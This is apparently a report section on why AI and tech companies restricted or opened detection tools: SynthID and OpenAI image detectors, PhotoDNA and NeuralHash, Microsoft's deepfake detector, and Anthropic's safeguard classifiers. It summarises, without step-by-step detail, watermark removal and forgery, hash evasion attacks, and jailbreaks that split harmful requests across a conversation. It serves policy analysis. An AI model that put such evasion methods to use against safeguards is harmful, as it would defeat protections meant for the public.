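No case under the Act is publicly known yet. The California Department of Justice said in its press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law. The subpoena went to OpenAI as part of an investigation into a security incident at Hugging Face and other incidents involving OpenAI's models.

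## Image and audio detectors, first restricted and then opened

OpenAI and Google both let the public check images for signs of their AI before the laws of August 2026 required it. Each company had first limited its detector to selected testers, and both still withhold their text detectors from the public.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Announced a way to identify its images | October 2023 | August 2023 |
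| Let selected outsiders use a detector | May 2024 | May 2025 |
| Let anyone check images | May 2026 | November 2025 |
| Let anyone check audio | July 2026 | By October 2026 |
| Opened a tool that also reads other companies' marks | Not yet | October 2026 |

### OpenAI's classifier for DALL-E 3

OpenAI's first image detector was designed to identify pictures made by DALL-E 3, its image generator at the time, from their style, without a watermark. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, the detector was over 99% accurate on unmodified images in early internal tests, and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping. OpenAI still considered this too weak for "definitive conclusions". ETCentric's *OpenAI Developing 'Provenance Classifier' for GenAI Images* (2023) reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said not to expect a general release soon.

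In *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), a case study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, OpenAI explained its caution about releasing an image detector. It had withdrawn its text classifier partly because people were relying on it for important decisions despite its stated limits, and it feared that policymakers, journalists and the public would trust an image detector too much as well. OpenAI wanted to wait until the benefits were much greater than this risk, but admitted it didn't know how it would recognise that point. At the least, the tool would have to become harder to evade.

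The case study is also unusually open about reputation. One of OpenAI's goals was to match or exceed other companies' commitments and strengthen its position as "a leader in ethical deployment of AI". That goal is a reason to release something, but it also makes an embarrassing failure more damaging.

On 7 May 2024, OpenAI invited research labs and journalism non-profits to apply for access to its DALL-E 3 image classifier so that they could test it independently. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reports that, in internal tests, the classifier flagged about 98% of DALL-E 3 images, less than about 0.5% of images not made by AI, and 5% to 10% of images from other AI models.

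Because of the third figure, a flag was much better evidence that an image was AI-made than that it came from DALL-E 3. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 images, of which DALL-E 3 made 100, other AI models made 400 and photographers took 500. The classifier flags 98 of the DALL-E 3 images, 20 to 40 of those from other models and 2 or 3 of the photographs. About 98% of the flagged images are AI-made, but only 70% to 81% come from DALL-E 3.

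This was a sound reason for a limited release. It also suited OpenAI's interests, because a public detector with these error rates would sometimes have wrongly identified a fake made with a rival's tool as OpenAI's. Quartz reported that David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, told the Wall Street Journal that "election concern is absolutely driving a bunch of this work". Yet OpenAI had no public image detector when Americans voted that November.

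OpenAI seems never to have opened this classifier to everyone. The public tool it launched on 19 May 2026 instead checks for C2PA metadata and for Google's SynthID watermark, which OpenAI began adding to its images that day.

### Why pictures and sound carry a mark better than text

A text watermark can influence only the choice of words, and a passage of 200 tokens offers at most 200 choices. A 512-by-512-pixel picture contains 786,432 colour values, three for each pixel, and a watermarking system can change almost all of them slightly without anyone noticing.

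A simple scheme shows how much this helps. Suppose the system raises or lowers each value by a small amount a, following a secret random pattern of pluses and minuses. The detector multiplies the picture's values by the same pattern and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses roughly cancel out. In a marked one, all the small changes add up. If there are N values with a standard deviation of σ, the marked picture scores about

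a√N / σ

standard deviations above chance. With a change of one step on the usual scale of 256, and a σ of 50 steps, the score is nearly 18 standard deviations above chance. Losing three quarters of the picture would still leave nearly 9. By comparison, OpenAI's results for 200-token passages imply a signal of only about 3.

In practice, cropping or rotating a picture also moves the pixels, so the detector has to find the pattern again. Instead of using a fixed pattern, Gowal and colleagues train SynthID's encoder f, which marks pictures, together with its decoder g, which reads them. For a picture x and a random everyday change τ, such as compression, the training makes the average of

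ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

as small as possible. Here ℓ is a penalty for a wrong verdict, +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". The marked picture must also stay within a set visual distance of the original. The decoder therefore learns to recognise the mark after the kinds of damage that pictures suffer online.

Gowal and colleagues tested the version of SynthID for partners on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of change. With each change at its most severe setting, it detected 99.72% of marked pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best system detected 83.37%. SynthID's weakest result, 98.06%, came from severe combinations of changes. Google ran these tests itself, and none of the changes was a deliberate attack. Some pictures, such as logos with a few flat colours, are also hard to mark, just as code is harder to mark than other text.

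Audio also has plenty of room for a watermark, since one second of CD-quality sound has 44,100 values per channel. Rijo explains that SynthID places its signal in the frequencies of a recording. But there is much less evidence for audio, because neither company gave error rates when it opened its audio checks to the public.

Reading a watermark also avoids a mistake that style-based detectors make. NewsGuard reports that social media users ran a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, through Hive's public detector. The detector gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Some users then cited this result as proof that the prime minister was dead. A blurred background makes a video look more artificial, but there is no particular reason it would produce the secret pattern that a watermark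 detector looks for.

### How watermarks and metadata work together

C2PA metadata can record far more than a watermark can. In OpenAI's example from 2024, someone generates a picture of a caterpillar and then has the AI add a Santa hat. The metadata lists the tool and both actions, and a digital signature makes the record hard to alter. The partner version of the SynthID watermark can carry 136 bits, about as much as 17 letters, which is enough to identify a company or a customer but not to record a picture's history.

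The watermark is useful when the metadata is gone, so OpenAI's public tool checks for both, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains. If the tool finds neither, it does not give a conclusion about whether OpenAI's AI made the image.

Accepting either signal reduces misses but does nothing against forgery, since a forged watermark alone would produce a positive result. To prevent this, Gowal and colleagues suggest that the company store a compact fingerprint of every image it generates, and count an image as its own only if it has the right watermark and also matches a stored fingerprint. A forger would then have to defeat both checks. Storing so many fingerprints would be costly, however, and the company would need to delete them after a while, making older images impossible to confirm.

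Metadata could also help with the stigma that worried OpenAI for text. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that a SynthID mark means Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of an image. A real photograph can therefore test positive after someone uses that AI to remove a lamp post. The watermark doesn't show how much the AI changed, but the metadata may, if it is still attached.

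### Google's slower opening

When Google announced SynthID Detector in May 2025, it said it would start with early testers "before making it available more broadly" and gave no other reason for the restriction. That October, Gowal and colleagues argued that a watermarking system gives attackers the least to work with when it is used only inside a company, and that wider access exposes it to more kinds of attack. After an attack, a company can update its decoder but can't recall images that already carry a weak mark.

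A month later, Google let everyone check images in the Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). From then on, an attacker could test altered images by asking Gemini, so keeping the separate portal closed for almost another year did little to prevent evasion, at least by people who needed only a yes-or-no answer.

In 2025, the portal showed testers which areas of an image were most likely to carry the mark. Rijo reports that the public version shows only whether an image has one, though it still identifies the marked segments of video and audio. Google hasn't explained the change, but it fits the finding by Milis and colleagues that detailed results help attackers more than a plain verdict does, although they studied text.

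*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced the public portal on 7 October. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google confirmed to Simons that there is no other way to get access (*Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, 2026). The portal limits the number of checks per day, bans bulk checking by software and keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. These rules make it harder to try thousands of versions of a fake, but they also make it harder for a newsroom to screen many files.

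Google DeepMind's detector lost text support between the test and the public launch. An older version of the *SynthID* page invited people to submit a "text snippet", but the public portal accepts only 11 image formats, three video formats and six audio formats.

Poor reliability may explain the omission, but the law may too, since neither California's act nor the EU's code requires a public text detector. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations without Google's error rates for detecting Gemini's text.

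### Mistakes that outsiders found

The public checks in Gemini soon produced some contradictory results. In January 2026, the White House posted a doctored photograph that showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how its reporters checked the picture with Gemini. The first answer was that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI, and The Intercept published a story reporting this. The second answer was that the picture was authentic, with no mention of SynthID. The third was that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI.

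Google's staff couldn't reproduce the first answer and never explained it. Nobody outside the company could check which answer was right, because only Google had a detector for its marks. A very low false positive rate is little help to a journalist who can't tell whether the chatbot reported the detector's result correctly.

Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, traced another error to Gemini repeating its verdict on the first file when someone uploaded a second in the same chat. Schenk, a fact-checker at Lead Stories, tested this with real and AI-made pictures and videos in four chats, and colleagues got the same results. Gemini could report a marked video as unmarked because an unmarked photograph came before it. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem.

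Schenk suspected that the error came from the connection between the detector and the chatbot, not from the watermark itself. A separate portal avoids that connection, which is a good argument for the one Google opened in October. The episode also shows a benefit of public access, since outsiders found a serious error with a few simple tests and Google corrected it.

### What changed before the detectors opened

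In OpenAI's case, the clearest change was in the technology. SynthID lets OpenAI recognise its own images without guessing from their style, which largely removes the confusion with other models' images. It also meets OpenAI's condition that detection become harder to evade, at least for everyday edits. But Google had supplied SynthID to the chipmaker Nvidia by May 2025, a year before OpenAI adopted it, and OpenAI hasn't said why it didn't do so earlier.

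The law probably influenced the timing. OpenAI opened its tool 11 weeks before the European and Californian rules took effect. On 31 July 2026, it extended the tool to audio and let other software use it through an API. California's law, which began to apply two days later, requires both from companies whose AI makes audio. OpenAI presented the changes as improvements to its provenance work and didn't mention the law in its announcement, although it did when it turned to text in October.

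Google's decision is harder to attribute to legal pressure, because the company opened image checks to everyone more than eight months before the rules applied. But California's law was originally due to take effect in January 2026, so Google may have prepared for the earlier date.

Competition and demand also changed. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it wanted to keep up with other companies, and Google's public image check put OpenAI behind. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that OpenAI was the first major rival to put Google's watermark in its output. By October 2026, the South Korean company Kakao had joined as well, and Google DeepMind says Apple will follow. Each partner made a single portal more useful, because a reader no longer needs to guess which company's detector to try. People were also making a million SynthID checks a day, according to Google's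 figures in Rijo's article.

Meta and TikTok also opened detectors for their own AI content in the summer of 2026. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, links the new tools to regulation and the approaching US midterm elections. It also cites a July Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

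Meta's launch makes it less likely that reliability was the main reason companies across the industry released their detectors when they did. If they had been waiting for detectors good enough for the public, Meta would have had reason to wait longer. A shared deadline better explains why so many tools appeared within a few months.

### Whether public detectors have helped attackers

Researchers have shown that determined attackers can defeat image watermarks. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that an attacker can remove any AI image watermark without knowing the watermark's design, or even whether the image has one. *MarkNull* (2026) tested attacks on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 and reported a "catastrophic failure" of SynthID against the more advanced attacks. The sample was small, and the test used Gemini to check whether the mark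 was still there. Until mid-July, Gemini's answers were wrong for anyone who checked several files in one chat.

Attackers can also forge many of the watermarks that researchers have proposed. In *PGID* (2026), detectors for several such watermarks accepted nearly 100% of forged images, though the paper's own defence made them accept far fewer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a survey, cites an audit of watermarks for another type of image generator, which found that one marked image can be enough for an attacker to remove or imitate the mark without the key. Neither result concerns SynthID. According to AIChief's *Google's AI Watermark System Cracked?*, a developer claimed in April 2026 to be able to strip SynthID marks from images and insert them into others, but Google denied this.

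These results reflect badly on watermarks but don't show that public detectors made them easier to defeat. The Waterloo attack needs no detector, and anyone can get marked images by asking the generator for them. *MarkNull* used Gemini's public check to measure whether the attacks had worked, which a real attacker could also do. Milis and colleagues measured how much more often attackers on text watermarks succeed with a public detector than without one, but nobody seems to have done the same for images.

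There seems to be no confirmed case of a forged SynthID mark deceiving the public. Successful removal of a mark would be much harder to notice, because an image stripped of its watermark looks like any other unmarked image. The portal opened only in October 2026, so forgers have had little time to exploit it. Even if the portal gives them no technical help, it could make forgery more tempting, because a false mark can discredit a real photograph only if people check for marks and believe the result.

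The benefits are easier to see. In July 2026, a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely online. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reported that fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that the watermark had survived repeated screenshots and sharing on several platforms. Whoever made the picture either didn't know about the watermark or didn't bother to remove it, even though anyone could have checked for it in Gemini.

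## Abuse-image matching and deepfake video detection, kept to approved users

PhotoDNA, Microsoft's best-known safety tool, finds copies of known child-abuse images. Microsoft lets approved organisations use it for free but has never published how it works. Microsoft has less to gain commercially from keeping PhotoDNA closed than AI companies have from restricting their text-watermark detectors, so the case gives some idea of how a company restricts a safety tool when money plays only a small part.

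### How PhotoDNA recognises a picture

Software can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. PhotoDNA computes a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses the picture. The original version converted the picture to black and white, divided it into squares and measured the shading in each. A service then compares this hash with those of images that people have already identified as abuse, and treats two images as a match if their hashes differ by less than a threshold.

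PhotoDNA recognises known abuse images, so it can't find ones that nobody has reported yet. Microsoft notes that it can't identify a person or an object either. Microsoft launched it in 2009 with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that collects reports of such images (Microsoft, 2009). The year before, Microsoft, NCMEC and Hany Farid, the computer scientist who helped to develop PhotoDNA, had required the tool to recognise at least 99% of known abuse images and wrongly flag no more than one image in 50 billion, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*.

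### Who can use it

*How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (Microsoft, 2018) quotes a Microsoft lawyer who wanted to put the tool "in as many hands as possible". More than 200 organisations were using it by then. Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ* describes a free cloud service for companies that host users' content. A third party evaluates each applicant, and Microsoft may audit how customers use the service and tell NCMEC how many matches those customers find. Customers can test their systems on harmless pictures. Police can get PhotoDNA through the makers of their forensic software.

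Companies can also run the code on their own computers. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, licenses it free to members and non-members, usually within a week. The licence used to cover only child-abuse images, but Microsoft has extended it to terrorist content and to intimate images of adults shared without their consent.

The FAQ doesn't explain why Microsoft keeps the algorithm secret. The most likely reason is the detection dilemma, since an offender with a copy could keep altering an illegal image until it no longer matched. Microsoft also gets some publicity from the arrangement. The FAQ calls the service a great way to experience its Azure cloud, though customers don't have to move their own platforms to Azure.

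Farid blames the big technology companies' more than five years of inaction against abuse images on a lack of will, not on technical limits. He argues that they depended on advertising and feared that success against these images would leave them no excuse for tolerating other abuses. If he is right, the industry had a commercial reason not to look for the images, and a free tool made its failure to look harder to defend.

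### Meta's published alternative

In August 2019, Meta, then called Facebook, instead published the code of PDQ, its perceptual hash for photographs, along with a similar tool for video. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, explained that smaller developers and non-profits could then find abusive content more easily and exchange hashes with others. The chief executive of NCMEC, which had helped to launch a secret matcher, praised the release.

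People can use PDQ without applying for access, and researchers can test it without waiting for a leak. But an offender can also test in private whether altered images escape detection. Meta may have had less to lose than Microsoft by publishing its tool, because PDQ drew on pHash, a method that was already public.

PDQ's accuracy is modest by current standards. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested how well several methods could match altered product photographs to the originals. PDQ matched about half of the altered photographs when the threshold was set so that about 1% of unrelated pictures would match something. It never confused two different photographs of the same product. Newer neural-network methods separated true matches from false ones more clearly, so a service could apply a stricter threshold and lose fewer true matches.

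### What outsiders learned about PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA was kept secret for about 12 years, until software containing the algorithm leaked online in 2021. The leaked software let people compute hashes but did not show how the calculation worked. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) notes that published attacks soon followed the leak. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) gave the first mathematical description of the algorithm and reported serious weaknesses that could let people avoid matches, cause false ones or recover the rough shapes in an image from its hash. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of these attacks work on the version now in use.

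This is better evidence for secrecy than the watermark cases. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash held up fairly well against attackers who had no inside knowledge and worked under realistic limits. Knowing how PhotoDNA worked made the 2026 attacks much faster and more successful than earlier ones. But the weaknesses already existed, and the companies that relied on PhotoDNA had no independent way to discover them.

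The target of one false match in 50 billion also went unchecked. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. At the stricter of two settings, it missed 24% of the pairs that a person would consider the same picture and wrongly matched one pair of different pictures. At the looser setting, it missed 18% and wrongly matched 32 pairs. Steinebach had earlier reported much lower error rates for normal use. The choice of faces may explain part of the difference, since Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel think it probably increased false matches.

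They conclude that PhotoDNA falls short of its target by many orders of magnitude, but this depends on whether the target counts comparisons or uploads. About 200,000 photographs form nearly 20 billion pairs, so one wrong match among them is a rate of roughly 1 in 20 billion comparisons, close to the target of 1 in 50 billion. But a service compares every upload with a whole list. With a list of a million hashes, the same rate would produce a false match for about 1 in 20,000 uploaded faces. At the looser setting, it would be about 1 in 600.

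The 2008 requirement referred to images, not comparisons, so the larger figures seem the right ones to compare with it. But Farid did not explain how he reached the estimate of 1 in 50 billion he published in 2019. The European Commission nevertheless repeated it in a 2023 report as an estimate "based on testing".

Microsoft's statistics don't show how accurate its matcher is. The company scanned over 9.6 billion images and videos on its messaging services in 2024, identified more than 26,000 as abuse and later reversed its decision on 22. At a rate of 1 false match per 20,000 uploads, there would have been about 480,000 false matches. Either ordinary uploads cause far fewer errors than celebrity portraits, or staff reject most false matches before Microsoft counts them. The report doesn't include the number of matches that staff reject. Publishing it would help outsiders judge the matcher's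 accuracy without revealing how it works.

### Apple's matcher

Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check photographs for known abuse images when users uploaded them to iCloud. The phone would compute a perceptual hash called NeuralHash, so every user would have a copy of the matcher. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported on 18 August that a developer had extracted NeuralHash from an existing version of the iPhone's software. Hours later, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), someone else produced two different images with the same hash.

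Apple replied that this was not the final version. But within days, the computer-vision company Roboflow found two pairs of different pictures already in circulation whose hashes matched by accident. Apple had reported three false matches in its own test of 100 million images.

Apple planned to flag an account only after about 30 matches, followed by human review, so a single false match would not have led to an accusation. It put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's later tests suggest that about 0.06% of face photographs would falsely match a list of a million hashes. Someone with 10,000 such photographs would then have six false matches on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be about one in a trillion. With 20,000 photographs, it would rise to several in a million.

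Real errors may be less independent than this, because people keep many similar pictures of the same faces. The threshold also gives little protection if someone sends a victim 30 harmless pictures made to match, so human reviewers would have to notice the trick. Farid criticised the threshold in Fairbrother's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021). It would have let a person with 29 matching abuse images escape notice.

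The extraction of NeuralHash helped potential attackers, but it also exposed flaws before Apple started reporting anyone. Apple could not realistically have kept a matcher secret on so many phones, so the design should not have depended on secrecy. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, complained that Apple never seemed to have considered how adversaries would treat the system as a whole.

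Apple eventually withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. Critics were concerned about the false matches and also feared that governments would extend scanning to other material, such as political dissent. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and Apple has not disclosed what it is now used for. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple reproduced all their results on NeuralHash and was looking for solutions.

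Microsoft has since accepted a similar risk of extraction to help victims of intimate-image abuse. Its *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* describes a version of PhotoDNA that it gave to StopNCII.org, a service for these victims. They can compute a hash on their own devices and submit it without sending anyone the picture. This makes the reported weakness in PhotoDNA's privacy more important, since victims need to know how much of the picture the hash might reveal.

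### Microsoft's deepfake detector

Microsoft announced Video Authenticator on 1 September 2020, two months before the US presidential election. The tool estimated the chance that AI had manipulated a photograph or video, and could update that estimate for each frame as a video played. It looked for traces at the edge of a replaced face, such as slight fading. Microsoft tested it on videos from Facebook's deepfake contest but published no accuracy figures in the announcement.

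Burt and Horvitz wrote in *New steps to combat disinformation* that it was "inevitable" that deepfakes would "beat conventional detection technology", but that detectors could help in the short run. At first, news organisations and political campaigns could get the tool only through Reality Defender 2020, a programme run by the AI Foundation. Microsoft said the programme would guide participants through the limitations and ethical questions of deepfake detection.

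The stated reason for using a partner was therefore the risk of misunderstanding, not evasion. The newsletter Dynamically Typed described the limited release as sensible because people who make deepfakes compete with people who detect them. That is plausible, but it was the newsletter's interpretation. Burt and Horvitz cited the expected decline of detectors as a reason to adopt signed records of a file's origin, which would still be useful when detectors failed.

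Microsoft soon put more effort into those records. In February 2021, Microsoft's *What can we do?* promoted a system in which publishers sign their videos so that viewers can check the source. CBS News' *Creating a "lie detector" for deepfakes* later reported that Microsoft and Adobe had come to see detection as a never-ending arms race. Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced a public release or withdrawal of Video Authenticator. The short-term purpose it gave for the tool ended with the election, but it had said in the announcement only that access would "initially" be limited.

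Microsoft still builds deepfake detectors. It now recommends offering them to trusted partners through a service that limits queries and hides confidence scores, which its earlier tool, Video Authenticator, displayed.

### Why these restrictions were easier to believe

Releasing PhotoDNA publicly carries a specific risk that offenders could learn to alter illegal images so that platforms no longer recognise them. Microsoft also gives the tool to the organisations that need it most, and because the licences are free, it is hard to argue that the secrecy protects sales. Some of this also applies to Video Authenticator, but its purpose was broader and Microsoft explained less about the risks of releasing it more widely.

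Outside bodies make the arrangement more credible, though they are not equally independent. NCMEC has its own reasons to care whether PhotoDNA works. The Tech Coalition represents technology companies, and the FAQ doesn't name the third party that evaluates applicants. Their involvement makes it harder for Microsoft to refuse a deserving applicant for business reasons, but approving users doesn't involve checking the algorithm.

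Critics complained about this gap long before the attacks of 2026. *Can end-to-end encrypted systems detect child sexual abuse imagery?* (2019), a cryptography blog post, called it significant that the full details of PhotoDNA were not public. In *Inverting PhotoDNA*, Athalye complained that because the code was closed, few people had studied the tool and nobody had checked Microsoft's privacy claim. Microsoft still tells customers in its FAQ that nobody can reverse-engineer the hashes, although Deryck and colleagues have shown that the hashes can reveal rough shapes.

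The public can't inspect the list of hashes either, or check it against the illegal images behind it. So if a service wrongly flags a user, that user has to rely on the service's reviewers and appeals process. The wider licence adds to the concern, because deciding what counts as terrorist content takes more judgement than recognising known child abuse images.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel want developers to publish both the design and the testing procedures of perceptual hashes. Publishing the design would make PhotoDNA easier to evade, at least until Microsoft replaced it, while releasing the tests would carry much less risk. The researchers asked organisations with access to real abuse images to help with an independent evaluation, but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper. Such an organisation could run the tests itself and publish only the error rates.

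## Safeguard classifiers, some published and some kept private

Unlike PhotoDNA, which only has to recognise pictures that someone has already reported, a safeguard classifier has to judge requests and answers that nobody has seen before. OpenAI, Meta and Google have published such classifiers for anyone to download. Anthropic has described its classifiers for weapons-related content in detail but hasn't released them.

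### How a safeguard classifier works

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used two classifiers to guard Claude. The first checks the user's prompt and can block it before Claude answers. The second checks the answer as Claude writes it. After every token, it estimates the chance that the full answer will be harmful, and it stops Claude if the estimate passes a threshold. In a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, harmful material got out before the cut-off in about 1.2% of cases.

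The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, but allows school chemistry and explanations of how soap is made. Anthropic turns the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A version of Claude without safety training writes prompts that fit each rule, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
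2. Other models translate and reword the examples, and disguise some of them with known tricks for getting past safeguards.
3. A model invents new attacks, which Anthropic adds to the data.
4. Engineers mix in ordinary harmless text and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart.

If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples, without having to collect them by hand.

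The threshold determines how many harmless requests the system refuses. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype was hard to defeat but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. An improved version blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude's safety training alone. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points overall, and by more on chemistry questions, and it used 23.7% more computing power.

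Most of a system's refusals can be mistakes even if it refuses very few requests. Anthropic's 2026 system refused 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. If 10 of those million exchanges were dangerous and the system caught them all, the other 490 refusals, or 98%, would be mistakes. A detector that was wrong this often would be useless for disciplining students. It may be acceptable here because a wrongly refused user loses only an answer, while answering a dangerous request could help someone build a weapon.

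Anthropic made this choice openly when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its system sent them to a less capable Claude model and told the user. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. In August, after Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

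A classifier that misses some attacks can still be useful if building a weapon takes many steps. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an unrestricted model gives a novice a 95% chance of completing each step. With the classifiers, an attacker as good as the researchers' best tester would have an average chance of 77% per step. The chance of completing 50 steps falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. They acknowledge that this is only an illustration. Real people can ask again when a step fails, so the true benefit is probably much smaller.

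### How Anthropic cut the cost

Testers later found that they could spread a harmful request across a conversation so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore replaces the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. The new classifier was harder to fool but took 50% more compute, so Anthropic put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges for it to read.

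Suppose the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The first uses about a third of a unit and passes about 10% of traffic to the second, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. Anthropic then replaced the first classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal signals Claude already computes while answering. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of what it was.

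| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious holes found per million attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

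Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to compute and reduces refusals by 87%. That reduction is measured from the 0.38% figure in the 2025 paper. Compared with the older design in the table, refusals fell by only about a third.

The gain in robustness is also less certain than the table suggests, because testers found only one serious hole in the final system in 198,000 attempts. If the system were no better than the oldest design, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The stronger evidence is that no tester found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

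### What Anthropic has kept private

Anthropic has published a great deal about its method. The 2025 paper contains the full chemical-weapons rules and a page of practical tips to help others reproduce the results. The 2026 paper even gives the formula that combines the two scores for suspicious exchanges:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Google has published similar work on detecting misuse in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

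Anthropic hasn't published the classifiers' weights or training data, and neither paper seems to give a specific reason for withholding them. Sharma and colleagues say only that they omit certain details "to preserve system security". Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains its own redactions more fully. The company removed preliminary analyses, information that could help attackers, and "proprietary company information", but readers can't tell which reason applies to which redaction.

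Anthropic also faces a commercial obstacle that it doesn't mention. It made its main classifiers by further training Claude models that it sells, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so publishing a classifier's weights would give away much of a commercial product, even if the classifier were harmless. Anthropic could avoid this by training a classifier from an open model, though the result might be less accurate.

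Good test results also don't guarantee that a company always keeps its classifiers on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had disclosed an 11-month gap in its protections. Publishing the weights wouldn't have revealed the gap.

### The nuclear classifier

The case for secrecy is clearer for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, because part of the knowledge behind it came from the US government. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA had prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with the company.

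Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented prompts (over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic reported that it caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out.

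The absence of false positives is weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags harmless conversations. The three percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones if there were 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless nuclear conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in five. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

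Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the project "security theater", arguing that the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her argument underestimates what public sources contain. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work, which made it illegal to distribute. But building a weapon takes much more than a paper design, and Anthropic's test measured only how well the classifier sorted conversations, not whether Claude could have helped anyone.

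Phillips's case also suggests a legal reason to keep the training data private, since a collection of realistic weapons questions and answers might fall under the same law. The classifier would be less dangerous to release because it produces scores, not instructions, though those scores could still reveal which details the NNSA considers important.

Anthropic promised to share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, so that others could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. It also said it was making "these resources" available, but did not specify whether they included the list, the test prompts or the classifier. No public document seems to confirm what the other companies received. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) on nuclear security covers civilian materials and facilities, a different subject.

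### The published classifiers

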